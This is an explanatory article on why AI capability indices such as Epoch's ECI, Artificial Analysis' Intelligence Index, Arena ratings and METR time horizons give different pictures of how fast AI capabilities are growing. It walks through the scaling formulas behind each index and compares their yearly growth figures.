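# Why composite AI indices disagree about how fast capabilities are growing

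## What the indices measure and what it means for them to disagree

A composite index of AI capability combines a model's results on many tests, or in many head-to-head comparisons, into one number. Several organisations publish such indices for large language models. Some readers use them to choose a model, while others estimate how fast AI is improving by drawing a line through the best scores at each date.

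Indices can show very different trends over the same period. OpenAI's GPT-5 set a record of 68 on the Intelligence Index in August 2025, according to *GPT-5 Benchmarks and Analysis* (2025), a report by Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that runs the index. On 6 August 2026, the top score was 63, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Over the same year, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 12 points, from 150.0 for GPT-5 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Epoch AI, the research group behind ECI. The top Intelligence Index score fell because Artificial Analysis had switched to harder tests during the year, and scoring 63 on the new tests took a more capable model than scoring 68 on the old ones.

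That case has a simple explanation. It is harder to explain why one index shows growth speeding up while another shows a steady pace over the same months. Those disagreements come from how each index is constructed.

### Why a single test runs out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The tasks can be multiple-choice questions, competition mathematics problems or bugs to fix in a software project, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right.

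Such a score distinguishes between models only within a certain range. Epoch AI gives the example of two weak models, one far worse than the other, that both score 0%. (On questions with four options, the floor is 25%, the score expected from guessing.) Two very strong models that both score close to 100% are just as hard to tell apart. A benchmark is saturated when the best models have bunched up at the top like this.

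Better models get visibly better scores in the range between a benchmark's floor and its ceiling, and models now cross that range quickly. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Parts of a benchmark can saturate sooner. When Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted the second version of CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, it dropped 30 of them at once, because seven leading models had solved those in all five attempts at launch.

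Someone who follows one benchmark for years will therefore see scores stay flat, climb and then flatten again, even if the models improve at a constant rate. The climb comes later on harder tests. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at its medium effort setting scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and 19% on FrontierMath, a collection of much harder problems. A chart made in August 2025 would have shown the climb nearly over on the mock contest and just starting on FrontierMath.

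### Who builds the indices, and from what

A composite index draws on many benchmarks so that at any time a few of them can still distinguish between models. Using many benchmarks also reduces the effect of a developer tuning a model for one test.

ECI is a stitched index. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together, so that models which took different tests end up on one scale. It uses item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing that, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes, made it possible to compare students who had sat different exams. datamager, a pseudonymous Substack writer who built a similar index in 2026, explains the idea with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Its questions change every year, but a score from 2015 is comparable with one from 2025. If every model gets 15% on a new AI benchmark, including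 models with strong results elsewhere, the calculation attributes the low scores to the benchmark's difficulty and leaves the models' ratings unchanged.

ECI mostly uses existing data. The research version Epoch AI described in 2025 combined around 40 benchmarks and covered around 200 models. Epoch AI takes scores from its own test runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports, and lists a model only if it has at least four benchmark results. Developers choose which results to report, so their figures may overstate how good their models are. Using the other two sources reduces that bias but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI also re-estimates the whole index as new data arrive, so an old model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. The scale is a convention, fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

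Google DeepMind funded and took part in the research that led to ECI. The resulting paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), lists among its uses detecting a rapid acceleration in capabilities, such as one that might follow if AI systems took over AI research. So detecting changes in the speed of progress was one of the design's aims from the beginning.

Artificial Analysis launched its own stitched index, the Progress Index, in October 2026. It applies item response theory to the firm's evaluations, and the firm says it is meant to make models released years apart comparable. Artificial Analysis now uses the Progress Index for its charts of progress over time on *AI Trends*, but still uses the Intelligence Index to rank today's leading models.

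The Intelligence Index is a weighted-average index, which averages scores on a current set of tests using fixed weights. The tests and their weights together make up its basket. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in the basket of late 2026, in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and a general category of knowledge and reasoning questions. One of the more heavily weighted tests, FrontierCode 2.0, requires a model to change open-source software and marks the result by whether a maintainer of the project would accept it. Another, AA-Briefcase, gives the model tasks from business projects that run over several weeks and come with thousands of files.

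Artificial Analysis states in *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* that its website aims to help people choose a model and a provider. A test that every good model passes doesn't help a buyer choose, so the firm keeps replacing tests. Scores from each new version can't be compared with those published earlier, which makes the index hard to use for a long history. Globaia, a website with a public chart of the AI race since 2023, switched from the Intelligence Index to ECI in November 2026 because Artificial Analysis had re-scored only the newest models for version 5.

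Arena ratings come from people's votes. Arena, formerly LMArena, began as a doctoral research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, two models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote and turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo system in chess. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model appears in the ranking. Arena has no answer key or fixed list of questions, so the ratings depend on what visitors ask and which replies they like. This is deliberate, because Arena's founders regard human preferences as essential to building better AI. By its own count, Arena has collected more than 82 million votes. It makes money by selling evaluations,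 and its customers include the laboratories whose models it ranks.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is a useful comparison although it is not a composite. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are largely software work, so the measure is narrower than ECI. Its advantage is that hours of human work, unlike ECI points, are meaningful outside the index. Epoch AI left METR's tasks out of ECI when it launched the index, so the two series rested on separate evidence at that point.

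### Frontier, pace and acceleration

The frontier of an index is the highest score that any model has reached on it by a given date. Most new models do not raise it. On ECI, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro raised the frontier by only 0.3 points in October 2025. Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July 2026 and did not raise it, because Claude Fable 5 had already scored 162.5. The frontier cannot fall unless the index itself changes, which is why the top published score on the Intelligence Index was able to drop.

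Pace is the number of points the frontier rises on an index in a year. From August 2025 to August 2026, the pace on ECI was about 12.5 points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the true rise over GPT-5 could plausibly be from 9 to 16 points.

Acceleration is a rise in the pace between two periods on the same index, expressed as the ratio of the later pace to the earlier one. A ratio below one means that progress has slowed. Epoch AI fits one line to the record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and first became public in September 2024. That line rises 14 points a year. Its line for the record-setters among earlier and non-reasoning models rises 6 points a year. The ratio is about 2.3, but the lines overlap by more than five months, so they do not cleanly separate an earlier period from a later one.

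### What the indices can disagree about

Two indices can rank different models first. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the Intelligence Index and Claude Fable 5 led ECI, but their ECI scores differed by less than a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score. The rankings look similar lower down. The table compares the scores in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (17 July 2026) with Epoch AI's figures for the same nine models.

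| Model | Intelligence Index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 162.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 161.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 157.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56 | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | 158.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54 | 153.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 156.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 154.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 152.0 |

The same two models lead both columns, and GLM-5.2 comes last in one and joint last in the other. The order in the middle differs, as expected from indices that use different sets of benchmarks. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra is fifth on the Intelligence Index and third on ECI. These differences matter to someone choosing a model but have little bearing on how fast the whole field is moving.

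Indices also give different figures for the size of a year's growth, but most of these differences mean nothing because each index has its own unit. If Epoch AI had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 and GPT-5 at 200, the past year's rise on ECI would have been about 62 points instead of 12.5, for the same models. datamager's scale, which places OpenAI's o1 at 1200, puts GPT-5 at 1571 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1900, a gap of 329 points. The gap between the same two models on ECI is 11 points. Converting to percentages doesn't help, because the zero of the scale is as arbitrary as the unit. A move from 150 to 162.5 on ECI is therefore not an 8% gain in capability, and Epoch AI itself calls the absolute slope of ECI meaningless.

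Gains on one index can sometimes be converted into another's units, and the same progress can sound much larger in one unit than in the other. When ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation still held in 2026, the past year's gain of 12.5 points would correspond to a time horizon between five and six times as long.

Disagreement about whether growth is speeding up or slowing down is more meaningful. Acceleration is the ratio of the later pace to the earlier one, so the size of the unit cancels out. Multiplying every ECI score by five would make both paces five times as large and leave the ratio at 2.3. Epoch AI therefore treats relative changes in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress, even though it attaches no meaning to the slope itself. Two indices that tracked the same capability on evenly spaced scales should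 show about the same acceleration, whatever their units. If one shows the pace doubling and the other shows no change, either they measure different abilities or the way at least one of them was constructed has distorted its trend.

In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace of capability growth within two to three months. It proposes using this as an early warning that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The simulated data contained a single sharp break, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual. A bend in the index caused by the choice of tests or scale would also trigger the warning, so it is important to distinguish such bends from real acceleration.

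The even-spacing condition is the weak point. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point jump on ECI should be equally impressive whether it starts from 100 or from 140. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that any current measure justifies this assumption. Rates of change make sense for quantities like seconds, where every interval is the same size, and the essay finds no such scale for AI capability. It treats ECI's nearly straight line and the exponential curve of METR's time horizons as essentially the same trend with the vertical axis stretched. If that is right, one index can show steady progress and another acceleration for the same models without either being wrong.

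## How the scale can turn steady progress into acceleration or slowing

Stitched indices, weighted averages and arena ratings each use a different formula to convert results into points, and the formulas are short enough to compare directly.

### The three formulas

ECI rests on an equation for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b])

C_m is the capability of model m, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, measured on the same scale. The slope α_b (alpha) sets how fast scores on that benchmark rise as capability passes its difficulty. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope from the scores alone.

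Scores on two equally difficult benchmarks can rise at very different rates. Epoch AI puts both ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, at a difficulty of 145.4. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on ECI should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. Climbing from 20% to 80% requires about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Record-setting reasoning models have gained 14 ECI points a year, and at that rate the climb would take 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

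The S-curve becomes a straight line if one converts the score to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 80%, for example, means odds of 4 to 1 and log-odds of about 1.4. The log-odds of the expected score equal α_b(C_m − D_b), so an extra ECI point adds the same amount to the log-odds on a given benchmark wherever the model starts. It multiplies the odds by about 1.23 on ARC-AGI and by about 1.08 on WeirdML.

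A weighted average has no curve in it:

index score = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_n s_n

Here s_1 is the model's score on the first test, w_1 is that test's weight, and the weights add up to 1. In version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives its nine tests weights between 5% and 15%. A model that improves from 40% to 60% on a test with a 15% weight gains 3 index points.

The index mixes two kinds of scale because one of its nine tests, AA-Briefcase, produces a rating from head-to-head comparisons instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis converts this rating to a share by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, then setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Between those limits, 100 rating points always add 0.75 index points. On the percentage tests, the same improvement in a model adds less when its score is near the floor or the ceiling.

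Arena ratings come from a formula for the chance that model A wins a vote against model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. In *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) used this curve for the site's first ranking. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, or a 91% chance, and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance. One unit of log-odds is 400/ln(10), or about 174 points. In December 2023, GPT-4 Turbo was rated 1217 and the June version of GPT-4 was rated 1153, so the newer model should have won about 59% of their contests.

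Those two ratings come from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post in which the research group then running the site explained why it was giving up the chess method of calculating ratings. Chess ratings change after each game and give recent games more weight, because players improve and decline. Most language models stay the same after release, so LMSYS switched to a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all the votes at once, ignores their order and counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. LMArena kept this method and added an adjustment for the style of the answers. Multiplying the fitted numbers by 400 and adding 1,000 puts them in the range of chess ratings. Arena calls this step "purely cosmetic" because it changes no prediction.

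The arena formula and the ECI formula are the same equation in different units if a benchmark replaces model B and every benchmark has the same slope. Both indices use a log-odds scale, whereas most of a weighted average is made up of percentages.

### A steady rise on different scales

Suppose the ability of the best model rises by one log-odds unit a year for four years, from −2 to 2. The table shows this growth on several scales. The second column gives an arena-style rating, relative to a fixed opponent of ability 0. The other columns give the percentage score on a single test of difficulty 0, the average percentage score on five tests with difficulties of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the average percentage score on three hard tests with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. All the tests have a slope of 1.

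| Ability | Rating | One test | Five spread-out tests | Three hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −347 | 12% | 30% | 2% |
| −1 | −174 | 27% | 40% | 6% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| 1 | 174 | 73% | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 347 | 88% | 70% | 50% |

The rating rises by 174 points every year. On the single test, the yearly gains are 15, 23, 23 and 15 points, so a reader would see progress speed up, hold steady and then slow down. On the three hard tests, the same models gain about 4, 8, 15 and 20 points, which looks like acceleration throughout.

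The average of five tests rises almost as steadily as the rating, with yearly gains of 9.7, 9.9, 9.9 and 9.7 points. Each test adds most to the gain when the model's ability is near that test's difficulty. Because the difficulties are evenly spaced, gains on one test grow as gains on another shrink, and the average works roughly as a count of how many tests the model has passed.

This depends on how the tests' difficulties are spaced. With three tests at −6, 0 and 6, the yearly gain would vary between about 8 points when the model's ability is near one of the difficulties and about 3 points when it is halfway between two. The range of difficulties also matters. If ability continued to rise past 2 at the same speed, the average of the original five tests would gain 9.3 points in the next year, then 8.3, 6.3 and 3.7 in the following years, because the models would run out of harder tests. An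 average is close to linear only while it includes tests with difficulties well below and well above the best model's ability, at roughly even steps.

### The general rule

Let c(t) be capability at time t, and let g be the function that converts capability into index points. Better models get higher scores, so g always rises, but it may bend. The index at time t is g(c(t)). Its pace is g'(c)c', the steepness of the scale at that point multiplied by the pace of capability itself. The change in the pace is the second derivative:

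g''(c)(c')² + g'(c)c''

The first term comes from the bend in the scale, g'', and grows with the square of the pace at which capability rises. The second term is real acceleration, c'', multiplied by the scale's slope. If capability rises steadily, c'' is zero, so any acceleration on the chart comes from the bend. On a single test, g'' is positive below a score of 50% and negative above it, which is why the gains in the example first grew and then shrank.

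When the two terms have opposite signs, the larger one determines what the chart shows. In the single-test example, if ability starts at −2 and rises by 1 unit in the first year and 0.8 in the second, the score goes from 12% to 27% to 45%. The yearly gain in ability has fallen by a fifth, but the yearly gain in score has grown from 15 points to 18. The opposite happens higher on the scale. If ability starts at 0 and rises by 1 unit and then by 1.2, the score gains 23 points and then 17, so an acceleration in ability looks like a slowdown.

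The effect is larger when the scale is exponential, as it is for time horizons in hours. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* converts its index into METR's time horizon with the formula exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability in the research version's original units. The frontier was rising by about 0.55 of those units a year. Suppose it rose by 0.55 one year and 0.40 the next. A time horizon of one hour would grow to 7.6 hours and then to 33 hours. The index's growth would slow by more than a quarter, while the yearly gain in hours would almost quadruple.

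The marking rule of a single test can also make steady progress look like acceleration. GDP.pdf, which makes up 5% of the Intelligence Index, consists of questions about long professional documents. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion for the task, and the 100 tasks have about 13 criteria each (1,275 in total). Suppose a model met each criterion independently with the same probability, and that this probability rose from 85% to 90% to 95% over two years. The share of tasks passed would rise from 12% to 25% to 51%. The yearly gain would double because of the marking rule alone. Real criteria are not independent, so the actual effect is probably smaller, but it is in the same direction.

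### What a change of scale leaves intact

Some findings hold on any scale that rises with capability, however much it bends. The order of the models is one of them. So is the date on which one model overtakes another, or on which a developer first matches a rival's older model. Lags in months therefore survive as well. If a freely downloadable model in June equals the best closed model of January, the lag is five months whether the chart shows percentages, log-odds or hours. A lag that shrinks from twelve months to six has really shrunk on all of them. (A different set of tests may rank the models differently, and then the dates can change.)

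Only a linear change of scale, which multiplies all scores by the same number and adds a constant, preserves the relative size of two gains. Other changes can therefore alter how much progress appears to accelerate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that the frontier's pace rose in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of about 1.95. Converting the same history to hours would change that ratio. The paper also suggests thinking in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" and places o1-mini about half a jump above GPT-4. On a scale that stretched some parts more than others, o1-mini would still lie between the two models, but no longer about halfway.

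A bent scale distorts sudden changes in pace less than gradual ones. Capability is the same just before and just after a sharp break in pace, so a smooth scale has the same steepness g'(c) on both sides. That factor cancels out, and the ratio of the two paces is correct even on a bent scale. In practice, though, one has to estimate the paces from months or years of models on either side of the break, and the longer those periods are, the more the bend affects the ratio. The argument also fails if the scale itself has a corner at the break, for instance because the tests changed then.

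### Whether ECI is linear

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear and relies on this when it interprets changes in slope. The scale is linear in log-odds by construction, since each point adds the same log-odds on a given benchmark at 100 as at 140. But a point represents the same amount of capability across the scale only if the logistic curve is the right link between capability and scores.

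*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Epoch AI and co-authors at Google DeepMind, starts from the idea that a model's score rises in proportion to its capability until it hits the benchmark's floor or ceiling. The logistic curve is a smoothed version of this relationship and was not derived from a theory of capability. The researchers also tried the unsmoothed version, a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%. It fitted the data about equally well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, and the two did similarly well at predicting held-out scores.

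On a single test, going from 73% to 88% is as large a gain as going from 50% to 73% under the logistic curve, but only about two-thirds as large under the clipped line. The scores alone do not show which curve is right. With many overlapping tests the difference shrinks, because a model near the ceiling of one test is in the middle range of another, where the two curves are much alike. In the Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability*, Lewis (2026) finds no good vertical axis for AI progress but accepts that the choice of curve affects the gaps between neighbouring models more than the overall trend.

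Lewis puts more weight on another assumption, that benchmarks can differ in difficulty and slope but all have the same S-shaped curve. Under ECI, a rise from 27% to 50% on any benchmark must therefore represent the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88% on that benchmark, whether it covers competition mathematics or questions about videos. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the data would determine only the order of the models, and the gaps between them could be almost any size.

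The best argument for treating ECI points as evenly spaced is that the index lines up with several quantities outside the benchmark scores, which a badly distorted scale would be unlikely to do. Epoch AI calculates the index without using release dates or computing power, yet in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* capability rose almost in a straight line over time and roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing power used for training. The index was also close to linear in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, explaining 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the single benchmarks that had enough data.

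The match with time horizons is weaker support than it looks. METR's method also fits a logistic curve, using the logarithm of task length as difficulty and the logarithm of the time horizon as ability, so the two indices will tend to agree about spacing. Lewis finds that METR's figures closely follow a plain count of the tasks solved, with each extra 6% of tasks corresponding to about one doubling of the time horizon. The evidence on computing power is more independent but thin. The researchers estimated the relation within only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the gain from a given increase in computing power differed between the families by a factor of up to 1.7.

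People's reactions offer a rough check on Epoch AI's claim that equal steps should be equally impressive. On an extended version of the research index, GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The second jump is about 1.6 times the first, but many people found it less impressive. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, and warns that the data on early models are sparse. Lewis explains this more simply, saying that the sizes of the gaps come from the model's assumptions, so nobody should expect them to match what people find impressive. Impressions are too unreliable for this case to refute Epoch AI's claim, but it does show how little support the claim has.

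### Whether any scale has natural intervals

Lewis's objection applies to every available measure, not only ECI. Each measures something related to capability, such as test scores or votes, but how the two are related is unknown. A loose relation is enough for ranking. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics. Concluding that the first is 50% better would require scores to be almost exactly proportional to skill.

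In Lewis's view, better statistics do not remove the problem, because each alternative has a drawback. An index could use only tests with equal slopes. A point would then add the same log-odds on every question, as in an arena rating. The intervals would be real, but they would measure the log-odds of answering test questions, which may not be proportional to skill. An index could instead drop the assumptions about shape and include every kind of test, but then it could only rank models, not measure the distances between them. ECI lies between these two options. Its points mean different things on ARC-AGI and WeirdML, and it still measures success on tests.

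A 100-point lead in Arena ratings predicts the same share of votes anywhere on the scale, but it may not always represent the same difference in quality. When prompts are so easy that both answers satisfy the voter, a much better model gains little in rating. Chess engines show the opposite distortion. The best ones never lose to a human, so the odds would imply that they are immeasurably better, even though they never lose partly because they don't blunder.

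Time horizons are the hardest case, and critics of benchmark charts disagree about them. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, objects to most scores because the designer's choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. It also questions whether combining benchmarks helps much, since 20 benchmarks with the same trend may contain only about three independent pieces of evidence. But it treats time horizons as one of the few measures with natural units, which Lewis disputes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. Lewis finds it more plausible that people need exponentially more time as tasks get harder for them, in which case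 an exponential curve in hours may reflect steady progress in ability.

That example also points to a weakness in Lewis's position. It works only because readers can judge the size of gaps and tell that one update was not a bigger advance than everything before it. Lewis concedes this, and accepts that capability is closer to linear in ECI than in an absurd transformation such as ECI to the power of 250. If so, the scale can distort the pace only so much, and a large change in pace can be meaningful even when a small one is not. A scale without natural intervals can also be useful for forecasting, since extending a trend that has been straight on it for years can still predict the next score well.

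The history of temperature, which Lewis also raises, is encouraging here. Mercury and alcohol expand differently, so early thermometers disagreed, but scientists reached a real scale by improving instruments and theory together. Lewis doubts that AI measurement is close to repeating this. The liquids differed only slightly, whereas the curves of ECI and METR's time horizons have different shapes. Taking the logarithm of the hours would bring the curves close together, but that assumes we already know which scale is right.

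If progress did not speed up at the 2024 break, the ratio of 1.95 would mean that each point gained afterward represented about half as much capability as a point gained before. A gently curved scale could not change that much within a few months, so the tests would have had to change. Lewis argues that they may have. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the time of the first reasoning models, which were especially good at such tasks. The slopes of the new benchmarks average about 1.5 times those of the older ones, or about twice if the calculation omits a term that pulls the slopes together. Lewis sees a similar transition in METR's tasks, where the trend steepens as models finish the very short tasks and move on to longer ones. The apparent doubling on both measures could then have a shared cause other than faster progress.

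Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may separate models more sharply, and ECI has a slope term to allow for that. If the term worked as intended, the acceleration was real. The 2024 break is so large that it is hard to attribute to the logistic curve, but its timing means the new tests could have caused it. A gradual change of 10% or 20% in ECI's pace would be even weaker evidence of a real change in capability growth, because a modest bend in the scale could produce it even if the tests stayed the same.

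## Yearly growth on each index over the same period

Three OpenAI releases divide the comparison into periods: GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the first public reasoning models (o1-preview and o1-mini) on 12 September 2024, and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The most recent period runs from GPT-5 to the latest record on each index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the latest ECI record in November 2026. The other series with usable figures end between February and July 2026, so the end dates in the last column of the table differ.

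ECI appears twice because Epoch AI has re-estimated it since September 2026. The unofficial stitched index is the one datamager built from Artificial Analysis' test results.

| Frontier score | GPT-4, March 2023 | First reasoning models, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Latest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, December 2026 values | 122 | 135 | 150 | 173 (November 2026) |
| ECI, September 2026 values | 126.2 | 136.6 | 150.0 | 162.5 (June 2026) |
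| Progress Index | unavailable | unavailable | unavailable | unavailable |
| Unofficial stitched index | unavailable | 1200 (o1, December 2024) | 1571 | 1900 (July 2026) |
| Intelligence Index, version 4.0 | unavailable | unavailable | unavailable | 61.4 (May 2026), up from 51 (December 2025) |
| Top arena text rating | unavailable | unavailable | unavailable | unavailable |
| Time horizon | 3.5 minutes | unavailable | 214 minutes | 719 minutes (February 2026) |

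The next table shows the yearly growth calculated from these scores. Each ratio divides a growth figure by the one before it. Growth in the time horizon is measured in doublings per year, because each doubling is an equal step on a logarithmic scale.

| Pace per year | GPT-4 to first reasoning models | First reasoning models to GPT-5 | Ratio | Since GPT-5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, December 2026 values | 8.7 | 16.7 | 1.9 | about 18 | 1.1 |
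| ECI, September 2026 values | 7.0 | 14.8 | 2.1 | 14.9 | 1.0 |
| Unofficial stitched index | unavailable | 582 | unavailable | 358 | 0.6 |
| Intelligence Index, version 4.0 | unavailable | unavailable | unavailable | 23 | unavailable |
| Time horizon, in doublings | 2.5 (both periods together) | 2.5 (both periods together) | unavailable | 3.5 | 1.4 |

### ECI before and after the re-estimate

On both sets of values, ECI's pace roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived and has changed little since GPT-5. The September values come from a table in which Epoch AI gives each model a 90% interval, and GPT-4's is wide, from 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's true score were at the top of that range, the pace before reasoning models would be 4.4 points a year, and if it were at the bottom, 10.6. The later pace of 14.8 is higher than both, so growth sped up in either case, but the later pace could be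 anywhere from 1.4 to 3.4 times the earlier one.

Epoch AI now fits the index with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, and publishes the average of each model's range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 define the scale, so their scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's range describes its position relative to those two. Epoch AI also requires at least four of a model's scores to fall between 10% and 90%, where a benchmark can still distinguish between models.

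The early scores have moved the most. Epoch AI now scores GPT-4 at 122 (*GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*), level with Qwen2-72B, which Alibaba released 15 months later. In September, GPT-4 was about a point ahead. Epoch AI's score for o1-mini has fallen from 136.6 to 135 (*o1-mini*). Epoch AI has changed both its method and its data since September, and the published scores do not show which change moved them.

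Claude 3.5 Sonnet stays at 130 by definition, so GPT-4's fall widens the gap between the two models from 3.8 points to 8. The 15 months between their releases now show twice as much progress as they did in the September table, although nobody's models have changed. The pace before reasoning models rises from 7.0 to 8.7 points a year as a result. The pace from o1-mini to GPT-5 rises by a smaller proportion, from 14.8 to 16.7, so the ratio slips from 2.1 to 1.9. (The ratio depends more on the choice of boundary: with o1, which Epoch AI's *o1* puts at 141 in December 2024, it would be 1.3.)

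The growth rate since GPT-5 depends mainly on the end date chosen. Claude Fable 5 raised the record to 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model had beaten it by 1 September. The record rose by 14.9 points a year between the releases of GPT-5 and Fable 5, almost exactly the same pace as before. The rate falls to 11.7 points a year if the period is extended to 1 September, which would count as a slowdown of about a fifth. The record then rose to 173 in the autumn. Globaia, which copies Epoch AI's data at intervals, shows 174 and attributes it to Claude Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also places those two models at the top of ECI.

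Fable 5.2's score of 173 is not far enough above the earlier trend to show that growth has accelerated. The jump of about ten points in a few months followed a pause. Epoch AI's September trend line for reasoning models, extended to 26 November, reaches 168.6. The 90% prediction interval for the next record-setter runs from 165.0 to 174.7, so 173 is inside it, near the top. The comparison is rough because the line comes from the old fit and the score from the new one.

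### Series with missing figures

Artificial Analysis shows the Progress Index over time as a chart without a table of scores, so the index's row is empty. The closest substitute is datamager's index, because it uses Artificial Analysis's test results. datamager keeps each model's published score fixed and fits new models and tests around it, whereas Epoch AI lets old scores change.

On datamager's scale, the frontier rose 371 points in the eight months from o1 to GPT-5 and 329 in the eleven months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the yearly pace fell from 582 points to 358. datamager describes a rise of nearly 1,900 points in three and a half years, which implies that the frontier started close to zero in early 2023. If so, it rose by an average of 600 to 700 points a year before o1, and the pace has fallen twice. The current pace is uncertain even in datamager's projections to the end of 2027,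 which use both 519 and 302 points a year and end more than 300 points apart.

Intelligence Index scores are comparable only within the same version. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, led version 4.0 with 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. By 7 June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 61.4, according to a copy of the ranking in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). If both scores belong to version 4.0, as they probably do, the frontier rose 10.4 points in about five and a half months, or 23 points a year. Artificial Analysis was no longer using that version by 17 July, when it listed Opus 4.8 at 56. The current leader has 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, on a basket that shares no published history with version 4.0.

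The five and a half months give one pace for each index, but no ratio between an earlier and a later pace. Splitting the period shows how uneven growth is over such short spans. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February 2026, scored 57.2 on the Intelligence Index, so that index gained 6.2 of its 10.4 points in the first ten weeks. ECI's frontier gained 6.6 points between the releases of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.8, but only 1.2 of them in the first ten weeks. The split would suggest a sharp slowdown that spring on the Intelligence Index and a sharp acceleration on ECI. Both results depend on the release dates of a handful of models, and neither is good evidence of a change in pace.

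The arena row is empty because the top ratings published on the 2023 and 2026 leaderboards can't be compared directly. The adjustment for writing style was added after 2023, so the two ratings were calculated differently.

### METR's doubling times

METR has published several doubling times for its time horizon, and the differences between them are easy to mistake for changes in AI progress. The original estimate, in March 2025, was about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and compared the results on the old and new sets.

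| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| 2023 onward | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| 2024 onward | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The top row barely changes, partly because METR carried over its old estimates for models released before 2023 instead of retesting them. From 2023 onward, the new tasks raise the pace from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8. The two sets of models overlap heavily, so most of this increase comes from the change in measurement. METR's estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, which makes the line between them steeper.

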